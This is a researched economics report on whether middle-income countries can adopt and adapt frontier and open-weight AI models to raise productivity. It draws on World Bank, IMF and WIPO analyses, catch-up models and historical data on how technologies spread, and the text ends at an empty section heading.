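# Can middle-income countries absorb frontier AI? What open-weight models change

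## What absorbing frontier AI means

Frontier AI models are the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time. They write and translate, answer technical questions, produce working software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and building them is too expensive almost everywhere else. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, the large American data-centre companies are on course to spend more than many countries produce in a year.

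Most people live in countries that will use frontier AI without making it. Economists have asked whether such countries can put a new technology to productive use before, about tractors, improved seeds, mobile phones and office computers. Technologies cross borders easily, but output doesn't always rise as a result. To absorb a technology is to take it in from abroad, adapt it to local work and get more out of that work as a result. The new element with AI is that some developers let anyone download a model's weights, its internal numbers, and change them, so a bank in Nairobi or a factory in Monterrey can have its own working copy of a very advanced system.

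### Which countries count as middle-income

The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income (GNI) per person: what a country's residents earn in a year, at home and abroad, divided by the population. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026), its statisticians take the previous calendar year's figure, convert it to US dollars in a way that smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates, and regroup the countries every 1 July. The present grouping covers 218 economies and holds until the end of June 2027. The thresholds, as Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) lists them, are these:

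| Group | GNI per person in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Malawi, Mozambique |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Kenya |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico |
| High | more than $14,375 | United States, Germany |

India stayed in the lower-middle-income group this year, according to Business Today's *World Bank rankings* (2026). The income groups for Kenya, Brazil, Mexico and Malaysia come from the World Bank's list for the previous year, and none of the four is among the six countries that changed group in July.

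The lower-middle-income group has 47 economies and 2.9 billion people, according to World Report Now's *Lower-middle income countries*, a compilation of World Bank statistics. The upper-middle-income group has 59 economies and 3.1 billion people, according to the companion *Upper-middle income countries*. Together they hold nearly three-quarters of humanity, but conditions vary widely. Output per person averages $2,481 in the lower group and $10,890 in the upper. About 63% of people use the internet in the lower group and 89% in the upper, and within the lower group the share ranges from 17% in Zambia to 92% in Kyrgyzstan. Some upper-middle-income economies are close to the high-income threshold. Malaysia had reached 86.1% of it in 2025, by the figures in the blog post *Malaysia inches closer to high income status* (2026), and Mexico about 95%.

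Income per person in dollars at market exchange rates is a crude measure of living standards but a fairly good measure of how affordable imported services are. World Report Now's *Mexico* puts output per person at $13,889 at market exchange rates and $25,868 after adjusting for lower Mexican prices. Haircuts cost less in Mexico than in Ohio, but AI chips don't, and subscriptions to American AI services usually don't either.

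The income groups are administrative categories, and a country can move between them without any change in how its firms work. Viet Nam moved into the upper-middle group this year after a long export boom. According to the World Bank, Jordan made the same move chiefly because its statistics office found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than earlier estimated, and Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%.

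China's income per person was $14,230 in 2025, according to Our World in Data figures reposted by the website Human Progress. That makes it an upper-middle-income country, $145 below the high-income threshold. But China also builds advanced models and publishes many of the strongest downloadable ones, so this report groups it with the United States as a supplier. "Middle-income countries" here means the others, except where a published average includes China. Those averages need care, because China's 1.4 billion people make up nearly half of the upper-middle-income group. China's output per hour worked is still much lower than that of high-income countries, which shows that a country can build excellent models long before its ordinary firms become very productive.

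### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from its *weights*, often hundreds of billions of numbers. The developer sets these numbers through *training*, in which the program repeatedly predicts what comes next in a vast body of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve later predictions. Further training on worked examples and graded tasks turns the model into a usable assistant. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

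*Inference* happens after training, whenever someone asks the model a question and chips run it through the finished weights to produce an answer. Each answer costs little, but every use adds to the total cost.

*Fine-tuning* is a second, smaller round of training. It starts from the finished weights and uses a modest set of new material, such as a few thousand of a company's old reports, to shift the model's answers in that direction. A cheaper way to fit a model to a job is to leave the weights unchanged and supply instructions and relevant documents with each question, which is enough for many purposes.

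With a *closed model*, the developer keeps the weights. The user sends text over the internet to the developer's computers, or to those of a licensed partner, and receives an answer. The developer sets the price, chooses which countries to serve and can retire a version that customers rely on. Some developers will fine-tune a closed model for a customer, but the customer cannot download the fine-tuned model.

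The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights. Anyone with suitable chips can then run the model, fine-tune it and keep using it after the developer abandons it or goes out of business, subject to the licence. Many users instead rent the model from a hosting company. Their daily experience is much like using a closed model, except that they can move to another host. The distinction may matter little in everyday use. For example, World Bank staff used DeepSeek Chat alongside closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to label text for their report on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek runs DeepSeek Chat as an online service and also publishes model weights.

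The developer of a fully *open-source* model also releases the training code and the training data, or at least a detailed account of the data, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share all of it. Newspapers often use "open source" for both kinds of model, but the difference affects what users can do. A Kenyan team can improve an open-weight model's Swahili by fine-tuning it, but cannot look up which Swahili texts the developer used, check them for errors or rebuild the model with better ones.

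"Frontier" describes how capable a model is, while "closed" and "open-weight" describe who holds the weights. An open-weight model can be a frontier model, although the best open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed ones by some months.

### Absorptive capacity

Two classic works argue that outside knowledge takes effort to use, even when nobody charges for it. The one about firms, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it to commercial ends. Cohen and Levinthal argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. A company's own research therefore produces inventions and also keeps its staff able to understand other people's. A firm that neglects a fast-moving field for long enough may no longer notice useful developments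 in it.

Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps had made a related argument about whole countries in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). They argued that schooling helps people judge and adopt new methods, as well as do their existing jobs. Better-educated farmers, for example, try a promising seed before their neighbours do. On their account, education therefore affects how fast a country closes the gap with the best available technology, a relationship they also expressed as an equation.

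Imam and Temple (2026) apply this tradition to AI and widen it in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. They treat years of schooling as one visible part of a larger bundle that includes management, finance, infrastructure and competent public administration. They also qualify the old hope that poorer countries grow faster because they have more to copy, since a large gap does not give a country the ability to copy well.

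Two of their historical cases had opposite outcomes. Tractors came to sub-Saharan Africa from places with different farms and different prices for labour and fuel. Many stood idle for lack of credit, fuel or repair shops, because buyers could import the machines more easily than the system that made them profitable. Mobile phones spread fast among fishermen in Kerala, in southern India, who used them to compare prices at several markets before choosing where to land their catch. The phones needed little local research because they removed one specific obstacle, missing information about prices. If both cases are good guides, a country's absorptive capacity varies by technology. A district that benefits from one technology may fail to use another, depending on whether each one addresses the district's main constraint.

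### The chain from access to catching up

Several steps separate a model's release from a country becoming richer. People need *access* to the model. They must take it up (*adoption*) and, often, fit it to local languages, data, rules and routines (*adaptation*). They must then produce more for the same effort (*higher output*), and if output rises faster than it does in rich countries, the country is *catching up*. Imam and Temple likewise separate adoption, intensive use, productivity and the share of work that AI could affect, and warn against inferring one from another. The World Bank uses a similar sequence, "adopt, adapt, and advance", in which advancing means building frontier models and the infrastructure behind them. It considers this last step unrealistic in the near future for most developing countries. The order is not rigid, since a firm can gain something from a tool without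 adapting it.

A hypothetical 120-person firm near Saltillo, in northern Mexico, stamps metal brackets for carmakers. When a customer finds cracked brackets in a delivery, it demands a formal report, commonly in the eight-step 8D format, that explains what went wrong, how the supplier has contained the problem, what the root cause was, and what will stop it happening again. The inspectors' notes are in Spanish, but the customer wants the report in English. One quality engineer writes all the reports.

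Access means electricity, a connection, a computer, a service that accepts Mexican customers and a way to pay for it. About 83% of Mexicans use the internet, according to World Report Now, so a firm in an industrial city probably has access, though this would be less likely in much of Zambia. Access can still fail if a confidentiality clause in the carmaker's contract forbids the supplier to send drawings or defect data to outside computers. An open-weight model on a machine inside the plant avoids this problem, provided the firm can pay for the machine and find someone to maintain it.

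Adoption begins when the engineer pastes in the Spanish notes and gets back a decent English draft. A firm may never get that far. According to the World Bank, the main reasons businesses give for not adopting AI or expanding its use are lack of information and lack of finance. A firm may also start and then stop, if the engineer tries the tool for two weeks, finds a made-up part number in a draft and goes back to working without it. A survey that asked whether the firm had ever used AI would still count it as an adopter.

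Adaptation takes more work. Somebody has to connect the model to the plant's defect records, load each customer's template and supply the local names for faults and machines. With an open-weight model, somebody might also fine-tune it on ten years of past reports. If the night shift writes on paper, or three shifts use three names for the same crack, there is no usable record to connect. A worse failure is a fluent report with the wrong root cause, which only someone who has investigated such faults will spot. Cohen and Levinthal's point about prior knowledge applies directly here. Firm size probably matters too, since the World Bank finds that gaps in AI use, including the gap between small and large firms, widen as the uses grow more complex.

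Suppose all this goes well. The engineer writes six reports a week, and each now takes one hour instead of three, which frees twelve hours. If nothing else changes, the plant's output stays the same. But if the engineer spends those hours finding out why four brackets in every hundred crack, and halves that number, the plant ships 98 good brackets in every hundred instead of 96. That is about 2% more from the same presses and staff. Economists would count it as a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured capital and labour do not account for. The gain depended on a manager's decision about how to use the time the model freed. Imam and Temple describe the same thing on a larger scale with computers, where productivity lagged behind adoption while firms reorganised.

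Catching up requires still more. One plant's 2% gain would not show up in national statistics. Thousands of firms, including workshops with no quality engineer, would have to repeat it and keep part of the gain instead of passing it all on to the carmaker or the model's owner. They would also have to improve faster than American firms. Mexico's income per person was $13,730 in 2025, about 15% of the United States' $88,810, according to World Report Now's *GNI per capita by country*. If AI raised both by 2%, Mexicans would be better off, but the ratio would stay at 15% and the gap in dollars would grow by about $1,500.

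Economists and development agencies disagree about which of these steps decides the outcome, and so about what governments should do. The World Bank argues that most developing countries should adopt existing models and focus on adapting them, which costs far less than building their own. Imam and Temple argue that access matters less than the capacity to turn it into productivity, so the same cheap AI may help already productive countries most. Another view is that a country whose economy depends on models made elsewhere, however well it uses them, is exposed to the prices, terms and politics of the few companies and governments that control them.

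## The case for adopting and adapting existing models

Optimists argue that middle-income countries can gain a great deal from AI without building any of it. The fullest statement of this view is the *World Development Report 2026*, which Gaurav Nayyar directed at the World Bank under the chief economist, Indermit Gill. Justin Yifu Lin, a Peking University economist who once held Gill's post, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument and puts more weight on open-weight models. When the World Bank (2026) launched its report in August, Gill called AI a "lifeline" for developing economies. The launch announcement suggested that they could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

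### Expertise where it is scarce

The case for adopting existing models starts with a shortage of skilled workers. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians per 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7, and training one takes almost a decade. Many poorer countries also lack agronomists, tax officials and people who know how to run a growing business. Earlier computers did little to relieve these shortages because they took over routine mental work, whose rules programmers could write down. Nobody could write down how an experienced agronomist identifies a disease from a blurry photograph of a leaf, but AI models can learn from examples instead of written rules.

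According to the World Bank, adopting existing models lets a country do more with few skilled workers. With a model's help, a junior extension officer, who advises farmers on the government's behalf, can identify pests and interpret soil readings, which used to require an agronomist. Someone with less training may be able to manage a bank branch if software handles the risk and compliance work. The World Bank also draws on what development economists call weak links, the idea that when production needs several inputs together, adding more of the scarcest one raises output most. A generator is worth more to a factory with daily blackouts than to one with steady power. If expert judgement is the scarce input in Kenya and plentiful in Germany, the same model should do more good in Kenya.

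This holds only where a lack of expertise is the main constraint. A correct diagnosis does little for a patient if the clinic has no medicine. AI can also replace skills that workers already have. A chatbot that advises Kenyan maize farmers gives them something they rarely had, while the same technology at an Indian outsourcing firm takes over account look-ups and scripted answers that the staff already handled well.

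### Others have paid for the models

Five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) are on course to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. After that, serving one more customer costs them little, so a user in Brazil can buy the resulting services without sharing the risk of the investment. Using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, cost about $20 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in late 2022 and $0.07 in late 2024. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and the newest models cost far more, but a firm that wants to sort customer complaints may need nothing better than GPT-3.5.

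The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron described a similar position in 1962 as an advantage of backwardness, since a country that starts late can adopt methods that others spent years developing. Open weights strengthen this advantage because local developers can change the model as well as use it. The World Bank argues that open-weight models also help people who never download them, because the competition pushes sellers of closed models to keep prices down or offer something better.

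### Adopt, adapt, then advance

The World Bank concludes from these premises that a country should first adopt existing tools, such as chatbots and coding assistants. This is quick because the vendor supplies most of what the tool needs. But bought-in tools often fit local conditions badly. One medical AI, which had learned mainly from rich countries' data, suggested too many laboratory tests for patients in Nigeria. A British tool for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients lost much of its accuracy on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. Gill therefore makes adaptation the main part of the strategy.

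The effort and cost of adaptation vary widely. At the low end, the city of Buenos Aires connected Boti, its WhatsApp chatbot, to its documents on more than 1,300 government procedures. At the high end, Chile's national AI centre coordinated nearly 200 professionals from 15 countries to make Latam-GPT by training Meta's open-weight Llama 3 further on a large body of regional text.

Advancing comes last and suits few countries. The World Bank's example is Sarvam AI, an Indian company that trained two models from scratch after the government gave it access to more than 4,000 specialised chips for six months. Training these models still falls well short of building a frontier model.

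There is less evidence that adopting and adapting models leads to building them. The World Bank points to Malaysia, whose firms assembled, tested and made simpler chips for decades before one of them, SkyeChip, launched a locally designed AI chip in 2025. But those firms learned by producing chips, while an office that uses an imported chatbot learns only how to use it. Fine-tuning and running open-weight models is closer to the Malaysian case, since it trains engineers in part of the work that model-builders do.

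### Small AI

Many places where expertise is scarce also have unreliable electricity and poor connections. The World Bank's answer is "small AI", which means tools that can work with whatever power, devices and networks a place already has. One form is a model with few weights. In 2022 the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion weights, which takes a data centre to run. By 2024 it had 3.8 billion, which fits on a laptop or a good phone and needs no connection. Another form is a model that does a single job, such as recognising a diseased leaf. The World Bank also counts large models in distant data centres if people can reach them by text message or an ordinary call. Its own examples span all of these:

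| Tool | What it does | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nuru | Identifies crop disease from a photo of a leaf | On the phone, offline |
| Cough Against TB | Screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough | On the phone, offline |
| PROMPTS | Answers new and expectant mothers' questions in Swahili | On its own server, by text message |
| Rori | Teaches mathematics by text message | Large model in the cloud |
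| Ask Viamo Anything | Answers spoken questions on a phone call | Large model in the cloud |

These tools share a label but differ in ways that matter for the argument. Nuru and Cough Against TB pick a category from a short list, so their successes are evidence for cheap, specialised software, not frontier AI. Rori and Ask Viamo Anything are small only from the user's side, and they stop working if the connection to the cloud fails. PROMPTS is the most direct example of what open weights add. The Kenyan organisation behind it adapted Meta's Llama to Swahili and runs the model on its own server, so it pays no fee for each answer and can keep mothers' messages in the country.

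In *Small AI, Big Bets*, a World Bank blog post from July 2026, Sangbu Kim and Jonathan Nagao describe a Nigerian start-up's tool that turns doctors' speech into structured clinical notes. It runs on a small computer in the hospital ward, without the internet. Kim and Nagao are also puzzled that so few start-ups with working products reach scale. This may be partly because the people who benefit can't pay. The World Bank accepts that a tool for poor users may never earn back its cost and that governments may have to fund it.

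Small models are also less capable, especially on complex or open-ended tasks, and they fail more often in unfamiliar conditions. For light use, a commercial service is cheaper than setting up one's own model. The infrastructure case for small AI is therefore strongest in poor and rural districts. It is weaker in a Mexican or Malaysian city, where an office worker can open a large model in a browser. There, the better reasons to use a small model are confidential data or a very high volume of routine work.

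### Eighty years, forty, twenty, six months

Gill's case for hurrying rests partly on a historical comparison. According to the World Bank, lower-income countries took up the steam engine about 80 years after high-income ones, electricity about 40 years later, and computers and the internet about 20 years later. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States. Within six months, middle-income countries accounted for half.

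These figures measure different things. The 80, 40 and 20 years are delays, which the World Bank describes in one place as the time a technology took to reach poorer countries and in another as the time before they used it widely. The ChatGPT figure is a share of visits, which can be high even when the total is low. Half is also less than these countries' share of the world's population, which is nearly three-quarters, or about two-thirds excluding China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT.

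The World Bank also makes a fairer comparison, using the same threshold for both technologies. Developing countries reached 3% of their population using the internet six years after developed countries did. For ChatGPT, the delay was five months. The ChatGPT figure counts devices and internet addresses, so it can count one person twice, but the difference is too large for that to explain. A better objection is that the comparison is between a web service and the network it runs on. Telephone companies had to lay cables and put up masts before the internet could spread, whereas ChatGPT needed only a browser on a phone or computer that people already had. Much of the reason ChatGPT's delay was so short is that this earlier investment had already been made.

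The early arrival of a technology has also been a poor predictor of how intensively a country goes on to use it. The World Bank cites research by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri finding that, with each new wave of general-purpose technology, the delay in arrival shrank but the gap in intensity of use between richer and poorer countries widened. ChatGPT may be repeating the pattern. By April 2025, about a quarter of internet users in high-income countries had taken it up, against roughly one in twenty in middle-income countries. The historical comparison is good evidence that countries now get access to new technologies quickly, but not that productivity gains follow.

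### Lin's second chance

Lin relies on open weights more heavily than the World Bank does. *Open-weight AI could give the Global South a second chance* (Zhao, 2026) reports an interview Lin gave after the September 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of 11 emerging economies that includes Brazil, India and China. Lin argues that the first three industrial revolutions left much of the developing world behind, but that this time the leading technology is within its reach. A developer in Jakarta can download an advanced model and adapt it without negotiating a technology-transfer agreement, the usual way for a firm to obtain foreign know-how. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts more than 151,000 models derived from Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. That count measures how much developers experiment, and nobody knows how many of those models are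 useful in practice.

Lin also argues that a country entering an industry for the first time can start with the newest methods, because it has no old machines to write off or routines to unlearn. Under his theory of development, New Structural Economics, the industry must suit the country's comparative advantage, meaning that the country's mix of labour, skills, capital and resources lets it produce relatively cheaply in that industry. Markets and production processes differ from place to place, so each country also needs local talent to turn a general model into something its firms can use.

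The latecomer argument works best for new factories and new sectors. Nearly 90% of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, mostly in farming, shops and hospitality, and a family shop that has traded for twenty years is not a latecomer in Lin's sense. Lin's condition also weakens the case for labour-saving technology, because where a country's advantage is cheap labour, employers in the industries he recommends have the least reason to buy it. Automated cutting and sewing machines have existed for decades, yet garment makers in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Viet Nam rarely use them because local labour costs less. This objection does not apply to AI that supplies a missing skill, such as diagnosing defects or writing to foreign customers.

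Lin's argument also fits Chinese policy closely, and the interview appeared on China Economic Net, a state-run news site. A day after Xi Jinping spoke at the summit, China announced five initiatives on AI co-operation, including a promise to lead a BRICS open-source AI community. It is also promoting a World AI Co-operation Organization as a forum for governing the technology. Lin contrasts an American approach that depends on capital and advanced chips with a Chinese one that depends on talent and open releases. The contrast is partly right, but Google and Meta have published weights too, as have developers in Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. The policy setting does not make his economics wrong, but it is a reason to treat the BRICS community as a promise until firms outside China can use it. Countries also need machines to run the weights, and lower-middle- and low-income countries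 together have only about 5% of the world's capacity in data centres that rent out space.

### What the optimists concede, and what they need

Neither Lin nor the World Bank claims that access is enough. The World Bank uses the word *complements* for what AI needs to be useful, such as electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and capable institutions. *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, an October piece by World Bank staff, argues that technology "is no longer the biggest bottleneck" and that without these complements access will spread faster than meaningful adoption.

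When Google tested an eye-screening tool in clinics in Thailand, the bottleneck shifted from a shortage of specialists to poor lighting, and then to slow and unreliable internet connections. The tool rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs because the lighting differed from that in its training images. Uploads that took seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute in the clinics, and one clinic lost its connection for two hours in a day.

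The promise of a century's progress in a decade is hard to reconcile with the World Bank's statement, also its own, that putting complements in place takes decades even when conditions are favourable. Both can be true only if many useful tools work with the complements countries already have, which is why small AI matters so much to Gill's case. Middle-income countries are better placed than low-income ones to use such tools. Most of their people are already online, and many of their firms already use messaging apps and ordinary business software, so simple uses can begin at once. Uses that change how a firm works need better records and better managers, which open weights don't provide.

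The optimists' case also depends on good models staying cheap and downloadable, although the World Bank itself calls the current supply of open models a closing window. It also requires local engineers to adapt the models and funding to maintain them after the pilot ends. Even countries that benefit may not catch up. At current adoption rates, the World Bank expects the productivity gain in advanced economies to be more than double that in developing ones.

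## The case that turning access into productivity is the limit

If AI reaches middle-income countries quickly and still does more for rich ones, the obstacle must come after access. A second group of economists argues that the obstacle is how long it takes to learn to use a technology well. Imam and Temple give the fullest version of this view for AI. They use the term *conversion gap* for differences in how well countries turn an available technology into productivity.

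Two of their historical examples illustrate what the slow part involves. During the Green Revolution, farmers could buy high-yielding seed before they knew when and how to use it, and they learned from their own harvests and their neighbours'. Factories gained little from simply replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came once owners reorganised production around power they could send to any part of the building.

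### A model of catching up

Nelson and Phelps expressed their argument about schooling and catching up as an equation. Let T be the frontier's productivity, meaning what a country would achieve if it put every known technique to use at once. Let A be the country's actual productivity and h its human capital, which in their model is the education of the people who decide whether to try new methods. Then:

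growth rate of A = φ(h) × (T − A) / A

The last term is the gap as a proportion of the country's own productivity. It equals 1 for a country at half the frontier's level and 3 for a country at a quarter of it. A larger gap means more to copy, so the country can grow faster. The multiplier φ (phi) is the speed of absorption, which rises with education and is zero without it.

Now suppose the frontier advances at a steady rate g. A country growing faster than g narrows the gap, which slows its growth. A country growing more slowly than g sees the gap widen, which speeds its growth up. It settles where the two rates are equal, so that φ × (T − A)/A = g. Rearranging gives the country's long-run position relative to the frontier:

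A / T = φ / (φ + g)

| Frontier growth (g) | Speed of absorption (φ) | Long-run share of frontier productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 0.02 | 50% |
| 2% a year | 0.04 | 67% |
| 4% a year | 0.02 | 33% |
| 4% a year | 0.04 | 50% |

In the long run every country with some education grows at g. Education decides how far behind the frontier it does so.

The third row is the worrying case for AI. If AI doubles the frontier's growth to 4% and the country absorbs new methods no faster than before, it falls from half of frontier productivity to a third. Half of that fall happens in about 12 years, and after 25 years the country is at 37% of frontier productivity. The country doesn't get poorer, though. By then it is about 22% more productive than if the frontier had kept growing at 2%, because there is more to copy. The same path can therefore look good to people who care mainly about living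 standards and bad to people who care about catching up.

The first and last rows match because a country's final position depends only on the ratio of φ to g. Imam and Temple distinguish a *frontier shift*, which expands what the most productive economies can do, from a *diffusion shift*, which changes which countries move towards them. In the equation, AI that speeds up research and the best firms raises g, while AI that makes existing methods easier to learn and apply raises φ. A country catches up only if φ rises by a larger proportion than g.

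Nelson and Phelps assume that the frontier's knowledge is free to everyone, yet the gap persists in their model. Publishing an AI model's weights brings the real world closer to that assumption, so their model implies that it narrows the gap only if having the weights also helps people absorb the technology faster.

Nelson and Phelps called their models partial and "excessively simple", and the numbers in the table are only illustrations, because nobody can look up φ for a country like Brazil. The equation also assumes that a country absorbs every technology at the same speed, but Kerala's fishermen took to mobile phones faster than any measure of Indian schooling would have predicted. The equation's most useful result is that improving absorption is worth more when the frontier moves faster. Raising φ from 0.02 to 0.022 lifts long-run productivity by just under 5% when the frontier grows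 at 2%, and by about 6.5% when it grows at 4%.

### Technologies arrive sooner, but countries use them unequally

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, provide most of the historical evidence for this view. Using two centuries of data, they find that delays in technologies' arrival shrank while gaps in intensity of use widened, which is the finding the World Bank cites. Intensity of use means how much of a technology a country ends up using, given its income.

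The estimates in an earlier presentation of the work, Comin and Mestieri (2014), cover 25 technologies. These are six of them, with intensity converted from logarithms into a percentage of the Western level:

| Technology | Invented | Average delay | Average intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 119 years | 98% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 74 years | 84% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 50 years | 40% |
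| Car | 1885 | 39 years | 32% |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 16 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 7 years | 38% |

The averages include Western countries, so the figures for other countries would be lower. The trend in intensity isn't smooth, since the average country used computers more intensively relative to the West than it used cars. But the average country got the internet 17 times faster than the spindle, and has used it much less relative to the West.

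Comin and Mestieri put the two patterns into a growth model to estimate their effect on income. Western incomes were about 1.9 times those of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. The model produces a ratio of 6.2 for 2000, and Comin and Mestieri conclude that the patterns account for about 80% of the divergence since 1820. Slow arrival of technology accounts for much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use accounts for it in the twentieth.

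Their explanation for the widening is that people learn to use a technology productively by using it. Countries that industrialised early built up know-how, which made each later technology easier to absorb. They consider this the most natural candidate after ruling out causes such as geography, which hasn't changed, but it is harder to test than the widening itself. If they are right, light use of AI has a second drawback, because a firm that only asks a chatbot for the occasional email learns little that would help it with harder tasks.

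Newer evidence casts doubt on whether the gap is still widening. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries. They estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. For technologies invented before 1990, the gap widened with each newer invention, as Comin and Mestieri had found. For 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, it narrowed or disappeared, with developing economies reaching 98% of the advanced level for 3G and 135% for 4G. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* presents this as a reversal and a chance for poorer countries to catch up.

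The reversal rests on measuring access rather than use. For the three networks, Fink and colleagues counted people living within range of a signal, whether or not they used it. Because the method also adjusts for income, a poor country whose masts reach most of its people can score above a rich one. For the internet, where the older data count users, their own estimate is about 44%. Mobile coverage did spread remarkably evenly, which is good news for anyone hoping to deliver AI by phone, but coverage doesn't show whether people in poorer countries use mobile data as intensively or as productively as people in richer ones.

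ChatGPT fits the older pattern so far. According to WIPO, it had users in virtually every country within days of its release. But an earlier World Bank report put deliberate adoption by firms at 8% in advanced economies and lower in developing ones.

### How long countries stay at the bottom

Imam and Temple ask how long a country that falls far behind the productivity frontier usually stays there. They took estimates of capital, human capital and total factor productivity (TFP) for 1960 to 2015, expressed each as a share of the American level, and sorted countries into four bands. The band boundaries are fixed at the 1975 quartiles, so a country moves up only by closing part of its gap with the United States. They then recorded whether countries changed bands over each five-year interval, which gave them 1,097 transitions.

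From these counts they estimated the chance that a country leaves the lowest band within five years. For TFP it is 11.4%. If that chance stayed the same in every period, the average wait would be 5 ÷ 0.114, or about 44 years. The same calculation gives 16 years for capital per unit of output and 32 for human capital. Countries have found it easier to acquire machines and schooling than to use them together productively.

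Human capital still helps predict which countries move. When Imam and Temple split the observations at each year's median for human capital, the average wait in the lowest productivity band was 79 years for the less educated half and 28 years for the more educated half. Their online summary gives about 65 and 25 years, from a second method in which a computer searches for the cutoff that best separates slow and fast movers. That cutoff was 67.6% of the American human-capital level, which leaves more than half of the observations below it. The lower group's wait is probably shorter because it now includes some better-performing countries. The median split is safer to quote because nobody chose it by looking at the results, and the second method's plausible cutoffs range from 40% to 84%.

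None of these figures is a forecast for a particular country, and the estimated wait depends on the method. When Imam and Temple measured transitions over ten years instead of five, the wait fell from 44 years to 30. When they replaced the quartiles with fixed boundaries at 20%, 40% and 70% of the American level, it fell to 8 years, because the threshold for leaving the bottom group was then much lower. The ordering holds up better than the number of years. When the countries, periods and type of boundary were the same, productivity moved more slowly than schooling, and schooling more slowly than capital.

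Access to technology improved enormously during the period, but the average wait at the bottom did not get shorter. It was about 38 years before 1995 and 56 years from 1995 onwards, when mobile phones, the internet and global supply chains were spreading. The difference could easily be chance, so it is not evidence that things got worse, but the optimists would have expected a clear improvement.

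### Does schooling cause the difference?

Imam and Temple reject the conclusion that a country should build more schools and wait, though the 79 and 28 years could be read that way. Their own checks considerably weaken the link with schooling.

The problem is that the lowest band covers every country below 65% of American productivity. A country at 63% needs a much smaller improvement to leave the band than a country at 25%, and it is also likely to have better schools. When Imam and Temple controlled for exact starting productivity, the coefficient linking human capital to escape from the band fell from 0.417 to 0.150. Also controlling for income reduced it to 0.028, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

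A second test gave stronger support for human capital. Imam and Temple measured how much a country's relative productivity grew over five years, rather than whether it crossed a line. The association held after controlling for starting productivity, income and capital. They estimate that a country whose human capital is higher by a tenth of the American level sees its relative productivity grow by about 2% more over five years. That is a moderate effect, and only a correlation. Countries with good schools also tend to have the other parts of Imam and Temple's bundle, such as good management and reliable power.

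Schooling may matter more than such exercises suggest. *Cross-country income dispersion, human capital, and technology adoption* (Amaral and Rivera-Padilla, 2025) models an economy in which better-educated managers choose better technology and hire better-educated workers to use it. In the model, differences in schooling and in barriers to adopting technology together make the United States nine times as productive as the average country in the poorest quarter. Schooling differences alone give a ratio of 5.6, and adoption barriers alone give 2.1. If managers cannot choose their technology, the ratio from schooling alone falls to 2.9.

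Free, downloadable AI models lower one barrier to adoption, but removing every such barrier in this model economy would still leave a gap of 5.6 to 1. The economic model also assumes that people who work for themselves, such as street vendors, can't adopt new technology at all, which is less plausible for AI. They are a large group in middle-income countries. In census data from 52 countries, they made up 43% of working men in the second-poorest quarter of countries and 30% in the second-richest. A vendor can't install a production line, but she can ask a chatbot on her phone how to price her stock. It is unclear whether this raises her income much, but the barrier is certainly lower than the model assumes.

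### Countries in the middle

Most of Imam and Temple's headline results concern the lowest productivity band. This band is not the same as the World Bank's low-income group, which is much smaller. In their baseline projection about half of all countries are in the lowest band 25 years on, so many middle-income countries must be there too. Others sit higher up, and for them the full table of transitions is more informative than the waiting times:

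| Productivity at the start, relative to the US | Fell within five years | Stayed | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 65% | n/a | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| 65% to 88% | 18.5% | 64.0% | 17.5% |
| 88% to 104% | 29.0% | 55.1% | 15.9% |
| Above 104% | 34.1% | 66.0% | n/a |

A country in the second band was about as likely to slip back as to move up. In the third band, falls were nearly twice as common as rises. So a middle-income country that has escaped the bottom doesn't keep rising automatically. It has to improve as fast as the United States just to hold its place, and many countries have failed to.

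The upper bands also need some caution. A quarter of the countries in the 1975 benchmark scored above 104% of American productivity, but it is hard to believe their firms were that productive. High oil prices, for example, can inflate TFP. Some of the falls from the top may reflect earlier mismeasurement.

Schooling is also less informative for middle-income countries, because Imam and Temple found that the contrast between better- and worse-educated countries was concentrated among those that started at the bottom. The figures of 79 and 28 years are therefore a poor guide to what more education would achieve in a country like Malaysia or Mexico. Such countries need to know why their gains fail to last, which the transition counts can't explain. Temporary setbacks are part of the reason, since Imam and Temple report in related work that wars and debt crises affect movement up and down the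 income ranking.

### What AI would have to change

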